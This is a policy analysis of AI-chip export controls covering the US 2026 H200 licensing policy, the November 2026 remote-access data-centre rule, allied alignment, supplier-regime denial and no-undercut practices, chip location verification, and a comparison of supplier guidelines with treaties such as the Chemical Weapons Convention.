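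BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so the TPP limit seems to have been chosen to fit it. Both chips are far above the main licensing threshold, a TPP of 4,800.

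The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote access.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment.

Another American licence condition can influence which orders a foreign manufacturer accepts. The exporter must show that making chips for China will not take up factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American customers. For Nvidia and AMD, this mostly means TSMC's capacity in Taiwan.

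The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Officials still presume they will deny a licence to ship equivalent chips to China directly from Taiwan or South Korea, or to sell them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese company might therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). That argument gave allies little reason to refuse sales to China, because they had no share in the tariff and could not use the new route for their own exports.

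### Chips in exchange for assurances or investment

The Trump administration also negotiated with individual buyers after it dropped the 2025 framework. It agreed to send chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries promised to invest in the United States. In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered making such deals a general policy.

The department sent a draft rule to other agencies in late February. Freifeld reported for Reuters that under the draft, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, the department was considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

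The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence. These could qualify for an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster, which per-chip limits alone cannot do.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, after about two weeks. An unnamed American official said all discussions had been preliminary, while a former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a proposal that would have required American approval for exports anywhere in the world, so close allies would have lost the special position they had in the 2025 framework.

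Security assurances could form part of a common guideline, because every supplier benefits if a buyer protects its chips. But investment in American data centres mainly benefits the United States, so Japan or the Netherlands would have no reason to refuse a sale to a buyer that had invested too little there.

The administration continued to make individual arrangements. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the UAE received more favourable treatment in July 2026 and that the November rule preserved it. Most advanced chips for the UAE still need a licence, but officials review applications with a presumption of approval, and certain approved companies need no licence.

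### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, responds to a gap in shipment controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP figures. For the H100 and H200, whose TPP is about 15,800:

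12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the more exact figure of 15,832 per chip, the 758th chip exceeds the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review calculates it as 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its B300.

This limit is low enough to affect projects much smaller than the largest American training runs. It is less than half of what the 2025 framework let a single customer buy each year as a small order. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, whereas BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on 758 H100s would take more than ten years at 40% of their peak speed. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which the same 758 chips could supply in roughly five months.

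#### What a data-centre operator must do

The rule applies to operators outside the United States as well as to chip sellers. WilmerHale explain that it covers anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. In practice, an operator needs to do the following:

1. Find out where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and who owns or controls the customer directly or indirectly.
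2. Check whether other customers are training models for covered companies or supplying models to them.
3. Add up the computing power that covered companies can use, including at linked data centres that share work.
4. Give chip suppliers enough information about these checks. If the operator refuses, the supplier must presume that the sale needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt.
5. Apply for a licence before going over the limit. Operators that were already over it on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

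Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 200 to another. Together they can use about 11.1 million TPP. If a third Chinese company then rents 100 H100s at a linked site in Thailand, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. The operator should probably count the three customers together, even if they are unrelated, because the limit refers to companies in the plural.

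The operator also has to repeat the checks when its customers change. Chips already in a data centre can become subject to the requirement if the operator starts renting them to different customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt if the parties report the arrangement.

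BIS says that a 2023 rule has always required a licence to export chips to a data centre, even a smaller one, if a covered company uses more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, but BIS expects companies that broke the rule under its current interpretation to report themselves.

The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, although the same arrangement in Johor would need one.

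#### Five more countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Exports to any buyer in about 45 countries now need a licence, but American-owned companies in the five added countries are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month. So Microsoft can expand a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

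The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, add licence requirements or downgrade their status under American export rules. Governments in the region therefore have a reason to supervise their data centres more closely, but the threat leaves them little influence over the terms.

### What each policy asked of other governments

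| Policy | Close allies | Most other buyers | China | How a government could get better terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 framework | No national limit for 18 countries | About 50,000 chips per country, with extra routes for trusted companies | Denial presumed | Align its export controls and double its allocation |
| After May 2025 | No national limit | Earlier licence requirements for about 40 countries | Denial presumed | Negotiate its own deal |
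| January 2026 | No new demands | No new demands | Individual review of H200-class chips shipped from the United States | Not applicable |
| March 2026 draft, withdrawn | Approval possibly required | Government assurances for up to 100,000 chips, investment or security guarantees for 200,000 or more | Not the subject of the draft | Give assurances or invest |
| November 2026 | Customer checks at data centres | The same checks, and licences for five more countries | Licence for large amounts of rented computing power | Prevent evasion to avoid penalties |

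Only the first policy offered a general reward for matching American export controls. The UAE negotiated a better position, and most later demands applied to companies rather than governments.

### Evidence that allies follow

Supporters of acting alone can point to chipmaking equipment, where Japan and the Netherlands followed the American restrictions of October 2022 within a year.

The next step shows more clearly how American pressure can lead another country to adopt similar controls. In October 2023 the United States removed the 25% threshold for certain older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for two of these models, so ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead of the American one for permission to export them.

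The United States used a similar incentive in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the foreign direct product method further into chipmaking. The new rules on equipment exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and many other partners, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

Other suppliers' controls have also influenced American rules. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the American equipment controls of October 2023 were apparently meant to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted. Japan and the Netherlands also have their own security concerns, so American pressure may not fully explain their restrictions.

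The EU's control list is the best evidence that United States rules shape other suppliers' controls on AI chips. The EU adopted the American measure, total processing performance (TPP), and its 2026 update uses two of the American thresholds. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed on the measure or the thresholds, so the American rule was the most obvious source for both.

Some buying countries have also responded. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

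### Why matching American policy has become less attractive

The first argument against relying on United States rules to shape other suppliers' controls is that the United States has reversed its policies. EU member states committed to controlling powerful chips on 23 May 2025, ten days after the United States abandoned its framework. The EU control took effect in November, and the next month Trump announced the H200 sales. An EU government that had refused similar sales to support American policy would have looked foolish.

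The EU gave up little by making the commitment, because European companies sell few data-centre chips. The Netherlands has much more to lose from controls on chipmaking equipment. It kept its licensing rules but resisted American demands on the sale and maintenance of older machines, and it has opposed the MATCH Act, the bill in Congress that would press allies to align their controls with American ones. It is hard to ask ASML to give up Chinese customers while Nvidia is gaining them, although a government could argue that the machines matter more than chips because they let China build its own chip industry.

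South Korea has mostly adapted to American rules without copying them. It was not among the 11 countries counted in CSIS's study of matching controls. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China that need American tools. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the two companies lost their standing permission to supply those factories and received annual licences instead. This gives the United States a lot of leverage over the companies, but gives the South Korean government little reason to add its own restrictions.

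The United States also uses its leverage for purposes other than security. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* mentions a threat of tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips if production did not move to the United States. Partners will be more reluctant to match an export control if they suspect it also serves an industrial policy.

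Cooperation does not reliably bring better treatment. The November list included Malaysia despite its permit requirement, and Singapore even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration.

It is also unclear who makes American policy. BIS (2026) said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and could change again. A government that copied it now might have to revise its own law within months.

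Allies have kept adding items to their control lists despite the reversals, as the EU's 2025 and 2026 updates show. The reversals seem to have done more damage to cooperation on licensing decisions. A government can list an item without trusting the United States to keep its policy, because it can still approve sales of that item. To refuse a profitable sale, it needs to be confident that other suppliers, including American ones, will refuse it too.

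The United States can restrict most advanced chips by itself because TSMC and other leading manufacturers depend on American technology. It needs more help from the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, because their companies make machines that American firms cannot replace, and their engineers keep the machines already in China running.

### What Congress might change

Under the MATCH Act, which Congress may pass as part of its annual defence bill, the United States would rely less on persuading other suppliers to align their controls and more on forcing them to. An obvious way to enforce alignment would be to apply the foreign direct product rule more widely, for example by ending the exemption for Dutch and Japanese equipment. The threat might produce a quick agreement, as similar pressure did in 2023 and 2024. It would also encourage foreign manufacturers to redesign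 their products without American technology, though that would take years for the most advanced machines.

A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority over cloud computing. Introl reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by late November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. Until it becomes law, an American court could decide that BIS had no power to make its cloud rules, so allies have a reason to wait before writing similar rules for their own data centres.

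## Applying and enforcing a guideline

A guideline can fail because a company breaks the national law that puts it into effect, or because a government licenses a sale that the guideline was meant to prevent. In the first case, the government can prosecute the company. In the second, regimes rely on notices, consultation and the disapproval of other members, because nobody can prosecute a government for granting a license.

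### How members learn of one another's refusals

The denial notifications that regime members send one another are confidential, and they state what a government refused to export, to whom and why.

Some regimes also share information about approved sales. In 1974, the Zangger Committee agreed to exchange information about actual exports and licences for countries without nuclear weapons that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). This information can show that one weapons programme is buying from several suppliers, even if no single sale looks alarming.

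The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) commit participants to notify one another of both transfers and denials, but only those involving countries outside the arrangement. The rule therefore covers a refusal to sell to a Chinese buyer but not to a Russian one, since Russia is a participant. Russia also receives the notices about China, so some governments are probably careful about what they write in them.

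### How firmly members promise not to undercut

A notice that a government has refused a sale has little effect if other members can ignore it. Under a no-undercut rule, a member promises to consult that government before approving an essentially identical sale. The Australia Group's 2002 guidelines define "essentially identical" equipment as having the same or similar specifications and going to the same recipient. After consulting, the member may still approve the sale.

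The Nuclear Suppliers Group likewise expects its members to refrain from exports identical or similar to those that another member has refused, according to the Arms Control Association.

Wassenaar requires much less. Its founding text says that a denial notice "will not impose an obligation" on other participants to refuse similar sales. A government that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal must tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, so the goods may well arrive before the refusing government hears about the sale. This duty to notify applies only to items on two shorter lists of sensitive goods.

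| Group | Duty before approving a sale that another member refused | Legally binding | Covers AI chips as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Consult, and normally hold back | No | No |
| Australia Group | Consult | No | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | None, but report approvals of sensitive items within 60 days | No | No |
| European Union | Consult | Yes | Yes |

The EU's rule is part of its Dual-Use Regulation, so it also covers the chips and chipmaking machines that the EU has listed without a Wassenaar decision. The EU has no equivalent rule with the United States, Japan or South Korea for those items.

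### When a member departs from the text

The nuclear guidelines of 1978 include a procedure for a buyer that breaks its promises. Suppliers should consult each other promptly, establish what happened and agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear sales to that buyer. The guidelines have no such procedure for a supplier that breaks its promises.

A supplier that breaks a guideline usually faces diplomatic protests and awkward questions at meetings. Russia stayed in the Nuclear Suppliers Group after sending fuel to India in 2001, and China stayed in after selling reactors to Pakistan. The offender also finds it harder to object when others do the same, as with the American drone policy.

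Pressure is more useful before a sale, particularly when it comes from a government with something to offer or withhold, as in the American campaign over ASML's licence in 2018 and 2019.

### A 5,000-chip order

Suppose a company outside the group orders 5,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100 from a supplier in country A. At an assumed $30,000 each, the order is worth $150 million. In about 23 days, that many chips could provide the computing time that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. Country A's intelligence service discovers that the chips would go to a military laboratory, and the government refuses a licence. The company then approaches a supplier in country B, which has the same control list.

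With denial notices and a no-undercut rule, the case might go like this:

1. Country A sends the group a notice that names the company and the chips and gives a reason.
2. A licensing officer in country B finds the notice when the company's application arrives, and contacts country A before deciding.
3. Country A shares as much of its intelligence as it can.
4. Country B refuses the sale, asks the buyer for more evidence, or approves a smaller order with inspections. If it wants to approve the full order, country A can object before the chips leave.

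Under a rule like Wassenaar's, the officer would see the notice but could approve the order without contacting anyone, and would then have up to 60 days to report the approval.

Without notices, the officer sees a registered company with a plausible explanation of how it will use the chips, and country B approves the order in good faith. The laboratory gets its chips, and country A's refusal has only sent $150 million of business to a competitor. Country A's exporters will remember this the next time their government wants to refuse a sale. A no-undercut rule therefore protects a government's willingness to refuse sales as well as its security.

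Denial notices would not help if country B understood the risk and thought it acceptable. For most advanced AI chips, the United States could currently block both sales under its foreign direct product rule. The notices would be more useful for chipmaking machines, which Dutch and Japanese companies can often sell under their own governments' licences.

### Making companies comply

A licence application usually includes an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what, and promises not to pass them on without permission. Wassenaar publishes a list of common assurances for such statements. A false statement can help prosecutors, but an end-user statement does not verify where the chips are.

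Under the EU's catch-all controls on unlisted goods, an exporter that knows of a prohibited end use must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. A government can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence, as the United States did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, citing the risk that the chip would be used in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

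That example shows how quickly a catch-all works and why companies dislike it. A catch-all that relies on the exporter's own knowledge is weaker, because a company may prefer not to ask questions. American rules address this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Australia Group's no-undercut rule does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls, which also leaves a gap between governments.

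After a shipment, officials can visit the buyer to see whether the goods are still there, but they need the host government's cooperation. Since October 2022, US policy has been to put a company on a warning list if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and to consider much tougher restrictions after another 60 days.

There are also few inspectors. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reportedly had one export-control officer abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia, the region where it is most concerned about chip diversion. SIPRI warns that using export controls as leverage in trade talks puts more pressure on licensing and enforcement authorities that are already overburdened.

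In the United States, a deliberate violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei worth about $1.1 billion. BIS said the payment was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profits from those sales. But research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment, and with few inspectors that chance is low. In May 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to raise it by rewarding whistleblowers who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

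### Whether membership changes what governments do

*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early and colleagues, 2011) examines why states develop nonproliferation export controls in their national laws. Regime membership is one obvious answer, but it is difficult to test.

Export-control regimes select members that already have good controls. Wassenaar requires a state to "maintain fully effective export controls" before it can join. Members would therefore look stricter than other countries even if joining had changed nothing, so a simple comparison of the two would overstate the effect of joining.

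The comparison might also understate a regime's influence. Some governments change their behaviour in order to get in. The Arms Control Association says that Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the Missile Technology Control Regime. Other governments, such as those of Taiwan and Singapore, copy the lists without being members, which narrows the gap between members and outsiders.

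The date of joining can be misleading too. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly released archives to argue that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was incomplete when governments created it in the 1970s and only became functional in the 1990s. A statistical study that counted every early participant as a full member would partly measure the effect of a regime that did not yet work.

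Suppliers may also show restraint for strategic reasons. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) analysed a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers between states and found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, with no support for economic explanations. A government that refuses to sell an enrichment plant may therefore be protecting itself, and might have refused without any guideline. It is unclear how far this applies to AI chips, which companies sell in much larger numbers and for much more money.

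The EU and many governments copy the regimes' list entries almost word for word, which is strong evidence that regimes shape what governments put on their lists. There is much weaker evidence that regimes change which sales governments refuse. Most refusals are confidential, and nobody can observe how often companies decide not to apply because they expect a refusal.

### How many AI chips are diverted

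The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on press reports and other public evidence.

Even the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would be a serious leak. If all of them were H100s, their combined peak arithmetic performance would be about 2.2 billion TPP, close to the 2.4 billion of the million or so H20s that analysts expected Nvidia to sell legally in China that year. At the low end of the range, smuggling would have added only about 7% to the total performance of the legal H20 sales.

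Prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but only of the cases investigators find. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be roughly 60,000 to 80,000 chips. If prosecutors prove the charge, the lowest smuggling estimates will look too low, although the alleged sales may have spanned more than one year.

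Ansari points out that chip controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but the controls provide no way to do either.

### What a location check can show

One way to fill part of this gap is to have chips report where they are. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

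Maximum distance = 300,000 kilometres per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

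A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion can also cause a delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but not that it has gone to China. Officials would still need to visit a site when its chips responded late or stopped responding. Knowing which sites to visit would greatly help an agency with few inspectors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that they would let BIS concentrate its limited resources on smuggling.

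A location check also does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass, so the United States wrote a separate data-centre rule in November 2026.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses server data and communication delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep making its own visits after shipment.

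Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that do not comply.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks for advanced chips that leave the United States or move between or within other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

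By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said that the MATCH Act and a third chip bill would also be included. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence package every year for more than half a century, so the bill's chances looked good. The administration had engaged with lawmakers over the bills but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

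The committee's version leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. That version's definition of a security mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would have a year to impose the requirement, but could demand only techniques that were already feasible and appropriate when the bill became law. An earlier Senate version gave exporters 180 days to add location checks and required them to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

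The flexible wording partly addresses the industry's main technical objection. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. The company's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable. Still, chips are easier to locate when customers cooperate than when owners want to hide them.

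The commercial objection, that controls drive buyers to foreign suppliers, is harder to dismiss. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears that chip buyers will turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

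The comparison fits the MATCH Act better than the Chip Security Act. The satellite law made every sale harder, but the Chip Security Act could make some sales easier if its location checks work. Supporters say that officials could approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if they could confirm that the chips had stayed there, and some companies have backed the bill. However, BIS would have to relax its licensing, which the bill's supporters cannot promise.

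Buyers worry that a chip that sends its location to a foreign government might do other things too. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote off-switches. A location check does not need access to the customer's data, but a buyer would have to trust Nvidia and the United States not to add other functions later.

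Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, criticises the bill as too weak. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits with no electronic check, and an owner can prepare for an inspection if its date is predictable. Unannounced visits would be more informative, but the department would need more inspectors and the host governments' permission.

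## How guidelines compare with treaties

Supplier guidelines provide no inspectors and no procedure for dealing with a supplier that ignores them. A treaty can provide both, and some researchers want one for AI. The record gives only mixed support to the usual reply that treaties are too slow for a technology that changes every few months, while guidelines are quick.

### Three treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties. Its preamble, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, commits them to help the IAEA apply its safeguards. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty provides for their access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports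 the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every party, including the major powers. It had 193 parties at the end of 2019, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants as well as weapons stockpiles. Its members can suspend a party's rights, as they did with Syria in 2021. But inspectors need a government's cooperation. In 2019 Syria refused a visa to the head of a team investigating who had used chemical weapons there.

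The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is the closest of the three to a supplier guideline. Governments must assess each export of conventional arms and refuse it if there is an overriding risk of, for example, serious violations of humanitarian law. The treaty has no inspectors. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, so two of the world's largest arms exporters are not parties to it. The treaty also doesn't cover dual-use goods such as AI chips.

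| | Supplier guidelines | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 to 48 governments per regime | About 190 | 193 | More than 110 |
| How the technical list changes | Consensus | Suppliers keep a list outside the treaty | No objection, or a two-thirds vote | Each party keeps its own list |
| Who checks the buyer | The supplier's officials | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors | The supplier's officials |
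| Response to a breach | Protest and consultation | Report to the Security Council | Loss of rights, report to the United Nations | Discussion among parties |
| Notice needed to leave | None | Three months | 90 days | 90 days |
| What buyers get | A better chance of a licence | Peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament | Freer chemical trade, help if attacked | Help with building export controls |

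Voluntary guidelines can be stricter than binding treaties. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines, for example, require a buyer of enrichment technology to accept permanent safeguards, which would continue even if the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention updates its list

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what parties must declare and what inspectors can check. Schedule 1 contains the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses, such as sarin.

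Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the main text very hard to change. An amendment needs votes from a majority of all parties and none against, and every government that voted for it must then ratify it. The article has a simpler procedure for technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules.

Parties first used this procedure to change the schedules after the 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. The poison was not on any schedule. The dates below come mainly from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

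1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did this on 16 October 2018.
2. The director-general evaluates it within 60 days. He circulated his evaluation on 14 December.
3. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. It recommended adoption on 14 January 2019.
4. The change is approved if no party objects within another 90 days. One party objected.
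5. After an objection, the conference of all parties decides at its next session. It adopted the change on 27 November 2019.
6. The change binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces its approval. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the date as 7 June 2020.

Russia was the objector, according to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Its own proposal, made in November 2018, also met an objection. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia then consulted the three other governments and submitted a modified text in September 2019. Russia had dropped one of its five groups of chemicals. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

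Russia's objection delayed the Novichok proposal but could not have blocked it indefinitely, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Two days later it passed the budget that way, by 106 votes to 19, over Russian and Chinese opposition. The possibility of a vote probably made Russia more willing to compromise. Wassenaar governments cannot override an objection by vote.

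The procedure therefore works, but the evidence for it is limited. The parties had not changed the schedules in the 22 years since the convention took effect, whereas Wassenaar governments revise their list every year. Novichok agents also have no commercial market, so no industry stood to lose sales, but a limit on AI chips would affect some of the world's most valuable companies.

National law was slow here too. The United States added the new entries to its regulations in January 2021, almost 27 months after proposing the change (rule reproduced in Justia, 2021).

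### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which made export controls a legal duty for every member of the United Nations. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members without asking them to sign or ratify anything.

The resolution requires governments to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments must have "appropriate effective" controls on exports and on goods passing through their territory, with penalties for violations. The Council defined the relevant materials partly by reference to existing treaties and "arrangements", which include the supplier regimes, and did not write its own control list. The regimes' lists are therefore the obvious guide to which exports to control, though governments have no duty to copy them.

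A committee collects national reports and matches governments that need help with others that can provide it, but it cannot punish anyone. Several governments complained that 15 Council members had legislated for the whole world.

The Council could in theory use the same power for AI chips or model weights. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so it would have to be acceptable to all three. They might accept a duty to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but China would veto a duty to deny it chips.

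### Are guidelines faster?

| Text | Work began | Agreed | In effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | March 1970 | About 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2006 | April 2013 | December 2014 | 8 years |
| Change to the chemical schedules | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 20 months |
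| Resolution 1540 | September 2003 | April 2004 | April 2004 | 7 months |
| First nuclear suppliers' guidelines | April 1975 | January 1976 | January 1976 | 9 months |
| Missile guidelines | About 1983 | April 1987 | April 1987 | About 4 years |
| Nuclear enrichment criteria | February 2004 | June 2011 | June 2011 | More than 7 years |

New treaties are slow, partly because enough governments have to ratify the negotiated text before it takes effect. Guidelines avoid that step, which is an advantage in the United States, where a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

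The claim that guidelines are faster than treaties is much weaker for later changes. Updating the chemical schedules took 20 months from proposal to legal effect. A routine Wassenaar change takes up to a year to agree, and the United States then took 10 months to apply one recent set of decisions and 15 months to apply another. The enrichment criteria took longer to agree than the whole Non-Proliferation Treaty.

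The same nuclear smuggling network prompted both the enrichment criteria and Resolution 1540. The resolution, which is binding, took seven months, while the voluntary criteria took more than seven years. Fifteen governments negotiated the resolution, but more than 40 had to agree on the criteria, and any of them could block agreement. The resolution was also vaguer, which made it easier to accept. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that speed depends more on how many governments have a veto, and how much each stands to lose, than on whether the text is binding.

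### The cartel objection

Developing countries have long complained that supplier groups act like cartels, and in the nuclear case the complaint goes back to the London suppliers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but the suppliers' conditions threatened to leave the market for reactor fuel to countries that could already enrich uranium.

The objection is stronger in the chemical case, because the buyers had accepted inspections. The convention's preamble, in the Irish Treaty Series (2000), expresses a wish to promote free trade in chemicals. During the final negotiations in 1992, the Australia Group said it would review its export controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied, but it still has those controls more than 30 years later.

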